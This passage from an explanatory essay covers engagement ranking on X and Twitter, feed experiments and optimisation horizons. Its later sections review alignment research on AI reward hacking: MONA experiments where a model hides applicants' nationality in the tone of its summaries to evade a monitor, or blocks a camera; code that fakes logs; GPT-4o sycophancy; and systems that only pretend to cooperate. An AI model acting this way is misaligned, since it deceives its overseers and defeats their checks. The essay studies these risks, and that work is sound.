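| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Sum | | | 0.164 | | 0.267 |
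| After the discount for strangers | | | 0.164 | | 0.200 |

The angry post ranks higher because Ana is more likely to reply to it, even though she is five times as likely to like the photo and ten times as likely to report the angry post. If the photographer followed Ana back, a bonus for mutual followers would raise the reply weight on the photo from 5 to 20, and the photo would rank first with a score of 0.314.

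These weights partly make up for how rare each reaction is, according to a comment in the code that Foreground Digital describes. Hardly anyone copies a link, so that prediction needs a large weight to affect the score at all. The large weight does not by itself show that X is mainly trying to encourage shares, which is how Social Media Today reads it. The formula also uses the chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports other people have already made. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

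The weights also change often. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reads the early December 2026 release as weighting a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. X has also begun labelling posts that fish for replies, and says predicted replies no longer count for them. With that label, the angry post's sum would fall from 0.267 to −0.033. Mick could not confirm that X had turned on the last switch needed for this change.

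Published weights leave much of the ranking hidden, because the predictions matter just as much. An expert quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* made this point about an earlier release, in January 2026. Older versions had openly shown special treatment of Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained network produced the new ranking. X's head of product has since said that outsiders can run the ranker, but readers commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out that nobody outside the company can check that the live feed uses the same code. Facebook's feed also combines several models, and Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* warns that the models and their inputs "change frequently".

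### Other people's clicks

The angry post ranked above the photo partly because the model estimated Ana's chance of reporting it at 2 in 10,000. At 5 in 10,000, the post would have scored 0.147 and ranked below the photo. Ana may never have reported anything, so her own history can't show which estimate is right. Telling the two rates apart takes tens of thousands of recorded views, which have to come from other people.

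A network of this kind learns how people with similar histories responded to similar posts. If users in Manila start reporting posts like the stranger's, Ana's feed in Lisbon may change after the next retraining, even though she and the stranger have done nothing new. The order of posts on one person's screen for the next minute therefore depends on the past behaviour of millions of other people, much as the trade in Carteret depends on prices in Illinois.

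Ana's reply to the angry post also affects other people, because the system records it and uses it to help determine what strangers see next week. Her score for the post doesn't include this effect of showing it to her. Her own feed can change much sooner. X reuses a pool of scored posts for up to three minutes, so a quick refresh may bring back much the same feed, but after that her latest reactions can affect which candidates the system finds.

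### When only the next opening counts

Push notifications show what a purely short-term objective does, because the system can choose to send nothing. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies the alerts that Twitter sends to people's phones. The objective is the expected number of notifications a user opens, with later openings discounted by a factor γ. In the myopic case, where γ = 0, only the current notification counts. Even a dull notification has some chance of being opened if Twitter sends it, and none if it doesn't, so the best policy under the myopic objective is to send every notification to every user.

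With invented numbers, suppose a message has a 2 per cent chance of being opened. If the user ignores it, they become one percentage point less likely to open each of the next five. Sending it gains 0.02 openings now and costs about

0.98 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.049

openings later. Someone who cares about all six messages should stay silent, but at γ = 0 the later loss counts for nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues used Twitter's records to build a notification policy that accounted for longer-term effects. Users who had ignored several notifications in a row were less likely than usual to open the next one, and those who had opened several were more likely to. Some of this pattern could be coincidence, since a person who is busy all week will ignore many notifications whatever Twitter does. The researchers therefore tested versions of the policy that treated 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the pattern as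 cause and effect. For 33 days, they compared these on real users with Twitter's existing rule, which sent a notification only if its predicted chance of being opened was high enough.

| Policy | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send, usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.4% |
| Always send, limit raised by two | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.5% |
| Longer-sighted (20% causal), limit raised by two | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.2% |
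| Longer-sighted (40% causal), usual limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.3% |

Under the usual limit, always sending produced about 17 per cent more notifications but only about 3 per cent more openings. Yet it also had the best figures for daily active users, partly because anyone who opens a notification counts as active that day. O'Brien and colleagues worried most that people would turn notifications off for good, but this happened too rarely for the test to detect a difference. The experiment therefore shows that a short-sighted objective interrupts people more for little gain, but not that it drove users away within 33 days.

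Even the policy of always sending had a daily limit for each user. Without that limit, nothing in the objective would have capped the number of messages. Each decision concerned one user, but Twitter's system regularly made decisions for all of its users, so a poor rule affected everyone at once.

### The best match that loses a provider

Both users and content providers can leave a platform. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models a platform where each provider needs a minimum audience to stay. Its example has six users and three providers, and a provider leaves permanently after any period in which it gets fewer than two users. A user's reward is 2 minus the distance between the user's taste and the provider's content.

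Matching everyone to their favourite sends users 1, 2 and 3 to provider A, users 4 and 5 to provider B, and user 6 to provider C. Provider C has only one user, so it leaves. User 6 then has to make do with provider B, whose content is worth nothing to them. The alternative is to send user 3 to B and user 5 to C. Both of these users like the two nearest providers almost equally, so they lose very little. If the small difference in their tastes is set at 0.1, the rewards per period are:

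| | Favourites, first period | Favourites, every later period | Alternative, every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1, 2 and 4 together | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| User 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| User 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| User 6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

Matching everyone to their favourite provider is best over one period. Over two periods, it yields 18.4 while the alternative yields 19.6, and the gap grows from then on. The one-period objective doesn't count the loss of provider C, which is permanent and affects anyone in the world who would have liked C's content.

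A constraint can also remedy this without a longer horizon. Mladenov and colleagues keep the objective to a single period but let the system use a provider only if it sends that provider enough users to survive. They show that repeating this one-period solution gives the best long-run average if demand is the same in every period. Their alternative also protects provider C, even though it doesn't aim to be fair to providers, because user 6's enjoyment depends on that provider.

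This deliberately simple model assumes that the system knows everyone's tastes, that tastes never change, and that providers can respond to a shrinking audience only by leaving. Real providers often adapt instead, for example by copying whatever is doing well, which could reduce variety even if none leave. The model shows that short-sighted matching can damage a platform, but not how often it does.

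### Experiments on real feeds

Four experiments, all on American users, have tested how ranking affects people's feeds and political views. Most compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first.

Smitha Milli and colleagues studied what Twitter's ranking selected by showing people posts from their own ranked feed and from a chronological version, and asking how each post made them feel. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 election to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues left X's ranking in place but used a browser extension to raise or lower posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to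 the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. Some had to switch the ranking on and others had to switch it off.

| Experiment | People | Duration | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues (Twitter, 2023) | 806 | short surveys | 46% of ranked political posts were hostile to the other side, against 38% of chronological ones |
| Guess and colleagues (Facebook and Instagram, 2020) | over 20,000 on each platform | three months | people used the platforms less, with no detectable change in polarisation or political attitudes |
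| Piccardi and colleagues (X, 2024) | 1,256 | ten days | feelings towards the other party moved by about 2 points out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues (X, 2023) | 4,965 | seven weeks | switching the ranking on moved views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction; switching it off had no detectable effect |

A change of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be quite small. People who switched the ranking on became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Their party loyalty and their feelings about the two parties did not change.

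Gauthier and colleagues also found that posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11 per cent of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 27 per cent in the chronological feed. Political activists supplied 27 per cent, compared with 22 per cent. The ranking boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

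Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose for them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a later study with a similar result. Researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values, compared the answers with their feeds, and found that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts that matched them. One possible reason is that people often reply to things that annoy them, and in Ana's case a post likely to get a reply outranked one likely to get a like. The study is observational, so it can't rule out other reasons.

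### Why the results differ

Neither the Meta experiment nor the X experiment found a political effect from switching ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on X only when they switched ranking on, which Guess and colleagues did not test on Meta's platforms.

The researchers' explanation is that the ranking has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. People who switched it on saw more posts from conservative activists, and some began to follow those accounts. They still follow them after the ranking is switched off, so the posts keep appearing. In a purely chronological feed, people who had switched the ranking on would see a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. If years of ranking have already shaped whom someone follows, switching it off for a few weeks may change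 little.

Following an account has effects that outlast the ranking objective's horizon. In X's August weights, a predicted follow is worth 4 points. The score includes the tap on the follow button but not the thousands of posts the followed account may supply in later years.

The explanation is plausible but not certain. Only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the main result rests on about 1,200 people who had deliberately avoided the ranking. They were older and better educated than the other participants. The result holds after adjusting for these differences, but they may also differ in ways that no survey recorded. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stuck to the assigned feed, and about 85 per cent said they had.

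Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party in ten days by altering only the posts most likely to affect those feelings. Neither of the longer experiments changed them. Switching to a chronological feed changes everything at once, and the changes may offset each other. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. So one part of the ranking could have a real effect even if the ranking as a whole has an average effect of zero.

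The platforms differ as well. People use X for politics more than they use most other networks, and its owner's preferences may influence its ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought it, so his ownership can't be the only explanation.

### What experiments on individuals miss

An experiment that changes a few thousand people's feeds leaves everyone else's unchanged. Participants on a chronological feed still read posts by people who write for the ranked one, talk to friends who use it, and hear news that spread through it. These influences are the same for participants on the ranked feed, so they cancel out when the two groups are compared.

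A small model shows how much this can hide. Suppose a person's hostility towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

50 + 1 × a + 4 × A,

where a is 1 if the person's own feed is ranked and 0 if it isn't, and A is the share of the whole public whose feeds are ranked. When nearly everyone has a ranked feed, A is close to 1. People with ranked feeds then score 55, and the few whom the experiment has switched off score 54. The experiment correctly finds an effect of 1 point. But if the platform dropped the ranking for everyone, the score would fall from 55 to 50. If the 4 were −4, the same experiment would still find that ranking raises hostility by 1 point, although dropping it for everyone would make hostility worse.

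Nobody knows the real value of that second number. To measure it, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or language communities and compare them. There are few such groups, they differ in many other ways, and posts spread between them. Outside researchers can't run such a test without the platform's help.

Some evidence suggests that ranking posts for the next click affects the wider public, because people who make posts respond to the ranking. Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of an ordinary like. After finding that the angry emoji's high weight encouraged misinformation and toxic posts, the company cut it in stages to zero. Leaked company documents also record complaints from European political parties that a change in the ranking had pushed them towards more negative posts. A party that changes its tone affects even voters who have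 never used Facebook. But these are the parties' own accounts, and they had other reasons to attack their rivals.

### From individual feeds to a worldwide public

Ranked feeds depend on users worldwide by design, since X searches the whole platform for candidate posts and trains on its users' reactions. The experiments also show that ranking changes what individuals see and whom they follow, and can change how much they use a platform. On X in 2023, it probably changed some Americans' opinions on current issues.

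It is harder to establish whether ranking can help set off large events. Amnesty International's *X's Recommender System Technical Explainer* argues that X's design choices amplified false and harmful content about Muslims, migrants and refugees during the 2024 riots in Britain that followed the murder of three girls. That is plausible, because the weights reward replies and shares, and frightening news attracts both. But a causal claim requires an estimate of what would have happened with a different feed, and the rumours could also have spread through private messages, television or word of mouth. A worldwide loss of niche providers is plausible for similar reasons, but the support for it comes from a model.

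The evidence doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking has made the world's population more polarised. All four experiments measured effects only in the United States, and the two that replaced a whole feed found no change in how people felt about the opposing party. The Meta results don't prove that ranking is harmless either, because that experiment tested only the removal of ranking, and only for people whose friends, news sources and politicians still used ranked feeds.

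## Can training on short-term reward produce a reason to steer the wider world?

X's ranking had a lasting effect on whom some Americans followed, but a system can cause a lasting change without gaining anything from it. Imagine two recommenders that each drive chess fans off a platform. Engineers keep the first because it predicts everyone else's clicks well. They keep the second because chess fans are hard to predict, so its accuracy improved once they had left. Only the second was kept because the chess fans left, so more training would probably make the second better at driving people away.

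*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. An incentive to cause such a change is present if the change would improve the algorithm's performance. The incentive is revealed if the algorithm would learn to cause the change, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. In the chess example, the incentive is present if chess fans are harder to predict than other users, but whether it stays hidden depends on the training method.

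Such shifts can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and so makes its own warnings false. But side effects are not always milder than changes that benefit the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that work on removing incentives often assumes they are, and cites a simulated recommender as a counterexample.

### Why the next step normally doesn't matter

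Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner can do better by influencing its own future. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero and the loss is squared error, so guessing zero for each minimizes the program's expected loss at that step. But whenever it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, and the program can predict it perfectly.

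If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest guessing costs 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number costs about

0 + (1 + 0.5²) = 1.25.

The manipulative guess is clearly better over a long run, but ordinary training doesn't produce it, because after each step it moves the guess, g, in whatever direction would have reduced that step's error. The expected error on the second number is 1 + g², which has a slope of 2g, so every update tends to pull g back towards zero. The manipulative guess reduces the error one step later, but the new guess can no longer affect that error, and the update never credits the reduction to the earlier guess.

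This protection differs from one that comes from the environment. *IID vs Myopia* observes that if episodes are independent, no strategy that spans several of them can increase reward, so there is no such strategy to learn. On a platform, the same people return the next day with the habits they picked up, so a strategy that spans several days could increase reward. The only protection there is that training gives no credit for such a strategy.

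### Playing against yesterday's self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Cooperating gives more total discounted reward if the discount factor γ is more than 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a learner that is as short-sighted as intended should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because the learner gives up reward now to improve its own future inputs.

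Learners with ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts the learning rates. The rewards stayed the same and each learner still had a γ of 0, yet large populations often failed the tests. A learner that happens to cooperate for a while scores 0 at the end of the interval, while its defecting rivals score −0.5. The outer loop copies the cooperator, even though the cooperator's own training pushes it to defect.

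Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying. They occurred even when the interval was a single step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to receive the benefit of that earlier cooperation. The outer loop can therefore reward far-sighted behaviour just by favouring whichever learners are doing well at the time.

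One method, Q-learning, failed even without an outer loop. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher one. If the previous move were equally likely to be either action, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But a learner usually repeats its last move, so most defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. The two estimates can therefore end up almost equal. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

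Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, though learners in populations of ten with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

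Context swapping did not work well in the researchers' simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing a topic always makes users more interested in it, and users who dislike the top article visit less often, so the audience drifts as a side effect even under ordinary training. Adding an outer loop of 20 recommenders made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed 60 per cent, apparently because weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the opportunity to change their audience. Below that level, the outer loop caused less drift than ordinary training.

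These are toy experiments, and the researchers built the possibility of drift into the recommender, but they show that a reward covering one step doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Companies also run outer loops whenever they test several versions of a product and keep the winner. Twitter's 33-day comparison of notification policies could have worked this way, because a month is long enough for a policy to gain from changing users' habits, even if it decides about only one notification at a time.

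### Choosing by predicted session time

A learner can also become far-sighted because of what it predicts. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by predicting how long the user would keep watching over the whole session. Each choice was short-sighted in form, since the system picked the video with the best prediction. But the rest of the session depended partly on which videos the system would pick later.

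*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows what happens when a company repeatedly deploys such a system, records the session times and retrains the predictor on them. In reinforcement learning, measuring how well the current choices work out is called policy evaluation, and switching to the choices with the best measurements is called policy improvement. Under the right conditions, alternating the two leads to the policy that maximises the long-term metric.

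In an invented example, a user can start with a funny clip or with episode one of a series. The clip holds them for 8 minutes, after which they leave. Episode one holds them for 4 minutes, and then the system chooses again. It can show highlights, which last 3 minutes before the user leaves, or episode two, which lasts 2 minutes and always leads to a 7-minute finale. The first predictor knows only how long people watch each video on its own. The company occasionally tries the other options, just often enough to measure them. The predictions, in minutes, are:

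| Choice | First predictor | After one retraining | After two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: clip | **8** | **8** | 8 |
| Start: episode one | 4 | 7 | **13** |
| After episode one: highlights | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| After episode one: episode two | 2 | **9** | **9** |

Bold figures mark what the system picks. In the first round, it shows highlights after episode one, so sessions that start with episode one last 4 + 3 = 7 minutes, and the clip still looks better. But the data also show that episode two leads to 9 more minutes. In the second round, the system shows episode two, and sessions that start with episode one last 4 + 9 = 13 minutes. After the second retraining, the system starts with episode one. Although it has only ever picked the highest number, it has given up 4 minutes of immediate viewing because of what its own later choice will add.

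The data don't show why people stay. The table would look the same if episode one kept them watching by making them anxious or by changing their tastes. A system like this effectively has the horizon of its longest-term metric, so if it chose posts by whether the user would still have an account in a year, its horizon would be a year.

The result requires accurate predictions for every option, including those the system rarely shows. It also assumes that the audience responds the same way each round. Both conditions are hard to meet on a real platform, where news and fashions change and companies filter and reorder recommendations for other reasons. Nobody has measured how much these complications weaken the effect. But the direction of the pressure seems clear, and the pressure can arise without anyone intending it.

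### MONA

The best experimental evidence that a short horizon can help comes from Farquhar and colleagues. MONA, their method, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the program learns to take the action that maximises

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A, called approval, is the overseer's estimate of later usefulness. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the rewards that actually follow instead of r^A. A program trained with MONA can still do things that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

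MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward in an unwanted way by combining two or more steps that don't work separately. The researchers compared it with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at each step so that only the optimisation horizon differed.

| Task | Possible hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
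| Write ten tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are trivially easy to pass | High scores on its own tests, poor scores on hidden ones | Lower scores on its own tests, better scores on hidden ones |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text | Hide the nationality in the wording | Beat the best score possible without knowing the nationality | Roughly matched that score |
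| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Learned the hack when the horizon was long | Pushed in one box |

The first two settings used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. In the invented loan data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalties were negligible under both methods. To test whether nationality still mattered, the researchers changed only the nationality in the application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. In one case, the ordinary model summarised a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the teacher was English, it warned that the same income and expenses left very little to spare. The ordinary model was using the tone of its summary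 to pass a coded signal to its own second step.

The camera task, a simple grid world, allowed longer plans. Each box added 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01, so a second box was worth up to 100 extra moves. As the researchers lengthened the optimisation horizon, the program became more likely to block the camera. A horizon of one step was enough to do the job properly when approval was accurate, but noisier approval required a longer one, which narrowed the range of horizons long enough to do the task well but too short to hack it.

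This is good evidence that a shorter optimisation horizon removes some kinds of planning. It is weaker evidence about distance, because the tasks extend no further than a few documents or a small grid. The model's earlier training also affected which hacks it found. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid nationality in the wording instead of mentioning it openly.

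Farquhar and colleagues also undid MONA's benefit without lengthening the horizon. They replaced the overseer's judgement with the result a fixed copy of the model got by finishing the task. The model being trained still optimised one step at a time, but it learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy's decision, and nationality influenced the outcome again. The recommender that learned to start with episode one had the same weakness, because its one-step choices relied on measurements of what happened afterwards. A one-step horizon protects against planning only if later outcomes don't affect the reward in some other way.

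Several problems remain even when approval comes from judgement alone. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. Designers must therefore keep each step small enough to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm. The system being trained also has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. MONA may also prevent good strategies that nobody understands in advance, such as the move that baffled experts when Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. For this last reason, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for the systems that existed when they published it in early 2025.

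### Flattery takes only one step

A user can read a flattering reply and press a thumbs-up button within seconds. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Willison (2025) highlights the company's explanation that the combination had weakened the main reward signal.

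*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's automated evaluations did not detect the model's sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but their instructions covered tone and style, not sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Users soon complained, and OpenAI withdrew it.

This reward was based on feedback about single replies, but the resulting model talked to people all over the world. The control incentive was much narrower than the model's effects, because the reward depended only on the reader's approval of the reply in front of them. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that the training favoured lasting changes in what users believed or wanted. The user trials could have picked up slower effects, since they also measured how people used the product. But a single staff decision based on such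 trials exerts far less selection pressure than many rounds of automatic copying.

Some one-step objectives do reward wider influence. *IID vs Myopia* notes that a purely short-sighted predictor can still gain from a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a program announces each morning how likely customers are to start a run on a certain bank that day. If it says 5 per cent, people stay calm and a run happens on 5 per cent of days. If it says 99 per cent, people panic and a run happens on 99 per cent of days. Both forecasts are well calibrated, but their average squared errors are

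0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

A program that learned by trial and error and was rewarded for accuracy would score better by causing the panic. Its one-day horizon wouldn't prevent this, because the bank's customers react before the day is over.

A longer horizon can fix some short-term problems, as Twitter's notification test suggested. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds the example of clickbait, which wins the next click but makes users lose trust in later recommendations. Avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also makes slower influence worthwhile. In another of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first step, which scores −100, but he values each later step at +100, so the total reward is positive only if the horizon is longer than two steps.

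OpenAI's remedy carries a similar risk. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily instead. That should penalise flattery that people tire of, but it could also reward a model for making its users easier to satisfy.

### Penalties for late discovery

Paul Christiano describes how correcting an AI system's short-term mistakes might produce long-term goals. He was replying to Barak and Edelman, who had argued that systems with short-term goals could do most valuable work. Suppose a company wants an AI system to write good code. The company could judge the code without running it, or run it and see what users say during the first hour. Christiano expects the second method to work better, so competition will push companies towards it. But this method rewards any code that makes the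 first hour look good, including code that alters logs or fakes user reports.

Some weeks later, the company notices that customers aren't returning and finds the tampering. It labels these cases as bad and trains on them. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would later discover, which requires it to care about what happens well after the first hour. More rounds of late discovery would push it to consider still later dates. In the end, the only remaining failures would be ones that people could never correct, for example because AI systems had taken away their power to do so.

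Selection could have this effect even if nobody trains on the discoveries. Christiano imagines that 95 per cent of systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever it helps them, while 5 per cent have long-term goals and avoid anything that later reviewers might catch. If each review removes 80 per cent of the short-term tamperers, 100 systems fall to 24 after one review and about 9 after two. The share with long-term goals rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent and then to 57 per cent. Honest systems would also survive the reviews, so a real outcome would depend heavily on how many there were at the start.

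Edelman objected that this story requires companies to ignore a danger they have been warned about, and requires the tampering to stay well hidden, because otherwise it would hurt the company using the system. Edelman compared a misaligned system to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which firms already spend money to avoid. Another commenter preferred the comparison to climate change, since most of the harm could fall on other people, and training that made the visible failures disappear would look like a solution. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably cause some annoyance and cost. But a company that can quickly train away any failure common enough to affect its profits can keep going without fixing the cause.

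Barak proposed having one system write code and another test it, each with a simple measure of success, such as how fast a website loads. Developers might also stop training a system once it was in use, so that it had no stake in how its code performed. Christiano liked the idea of systems checking each other but doubted that people could judge between them once the systems had far more expertise than the people judging. He compared this to a layperson settling a dispute between senior engineers at Amazon who care only about looking good that day.

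Another commenter asked how a system trained on short tasks could understand long-term plans. Christiano answered that language models learn a lot about how the world changes over years just by predicting the next word, and that short training tasks might make a system worse at long-term work but wouldn't stop it from having simple long-term goals. Christiano also described a second route, in which a system that already has a long-term goal behaves well in training so that training won't change the goal. Edelman replied that a system with a suitable short-term goal should usually do better in training, because it wouldn't have to work out in each episode why good behaviour served its real aim.

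Christiano put the chance of a significant tampering problem at about 40 per cent if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022, and called this a wild guess. He put the chance that the second route would become serious and resist simple fixes at about 25 per cent. No experiment has shown the whole chain from late discovery to long-term goals. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated one link with an outer loop that selected learners for their later results and produced behaviour that each learner's own training discouraged.

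Training on reward can make a model care more about pleasing its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often. The experiment doesn't show how far into the future a model's concern with pleasing its grader extends.

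*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* goes much further, arguing that almost every reward function in current research would eventually produce systems that only pretend to cooperate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* is less definite about where training leads. It describes three kinds of motivation that could all do equally well in training, so good results there wouldn't show which one a system has. The system might want reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected. It might want something it could achieve only by gaining influence after training. Or it might have a patchwork of other drives that happen to produce the same behaviour.

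Even a system that cares only about its current reward might not act that way. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives a system 1 point in this episode and takes 10 from it in the next. A short-sighted system should press it, but if it expects its earlier selves to have reasoned exactly as it does, it may conclude that pressing means they pressed too, which leaves it with −9 instead of 0. One commenter on the post expects the most common kind of reinforcement learning to discourage such reasoning, and expects selection between whole policies, as in population-based training, to encourage it.

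A short-sighted system could also end up serving someone else's long-term plan. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that systems that seek only reward can often be satisfied with little, so people or other AI systems trying to seize power might offer them reward in return for help.

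## How do time, coupling and scale each set the footprint?

Training can limit what a system has reason to control, but not how far an action's effects spread. The spread depends less on the time left before a deadline than on how many rounds of reaction fit into that time. A simple model separates the roles of time, coupling and scale.

### Counting rounds instead of seconds

Suppose an action disturbs one part of a system by an amount u. That part has links to k others, and each link passes on a fraction g of the disturbance after a response time r. Each of those parts then passes it on to k more in the same way. A horizon T leaves room for

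n = T / r

rounds, and the total disturbance in round n is

u × (kg)ⁿ

until the system saturates, which happens when there is nothing left to disturb. The campaigner's average number of new shares per share was an example of kg. So was the number of contracts that the fund's program sold a minute later for each contract it sold now.

If kg is below one, the total over all rounds never exceeds u/(1 − kg), however long T is. If kg is above one, each round is bigger than the last. The table compares one second in a fast system with one year in a slow one.

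| | One second, r = 10 milliseconds | One year, r = one month |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 100 | 12 |
| Last round if kg = 1.1 | about 13,800u | about 3.1u |
| Last round if kg = 0.9 | 0.00003u | 0.28u |
| Total so far if kg = 0.9, including the original u | just under 10u | 7.5u |

The fast system completes eight times as many rounds in a second as the slow system does in a year, even though a year is more than 30 million times as long. With kg at 1.1, the fast system's last round is over 4,000 times as large as the slow system's. The horizon therefore matters only relative to the response time.

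Coupling determines whether extra time matters. When kg is 0.9, extending the horizon from one second to a day adds less than a thousandth of u, but when kg is 1.1, one more second multiplies the disturbance by 13,800 if the system is large enough for it to keep growing.

### What a thousand copies change

Scale sets the size of the initial disturbance. If a thousand copies of a program act at the same moment, the disturbance starts at 1,000u instead of u. When kg is above one, the extra copies mainly save time. For example, if kg is 1.1 and the system saturates at a million times u, one copy saturates it in 145 rounds, or about a second and a half in the fast system, while a thousand copies take 73 rounds.

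When kg is below one, adding copies changes how far away the effects are noticeable. Let k be 10 and g be 0.09, and suppose that a change of less than 0.001 in any one part is too small to register, much as a share price can't move by less than a cent. With u = 1, the effects register only within two links, on 110 parts. With a thousand copies and the same coupling, they register within five links, on 111,110 parts, and the horizon needs to be only five rounds long.

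This assumes the copies all push in the same direction. If 1,000 traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share, most of their orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about √1,000, or 32 shares. If they all run the same program on the same signal, the imbalance is 1,000 shares.

### Wide effects and weak reasons

The model also helps explain why an action can have wide effects that the actor has almost no reason to control. If k is 10 and g is 0.11, then kg is 1.1. After six rounds, a million parts share a total disturbance of 1.8u, but each receives less than two millionths of u. Even if all million reactions travelled back to the actor by the same routes, they would add up to only about three millionths of u.

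Numbers that many people watch are an exception. Thousands of traders follow the price of the E-mini future, so anyone who moves it gets a large and immediate response. Navinder Sarao could therefore have a reason to control a whole market for a few minutes, while a small trader has almost none.

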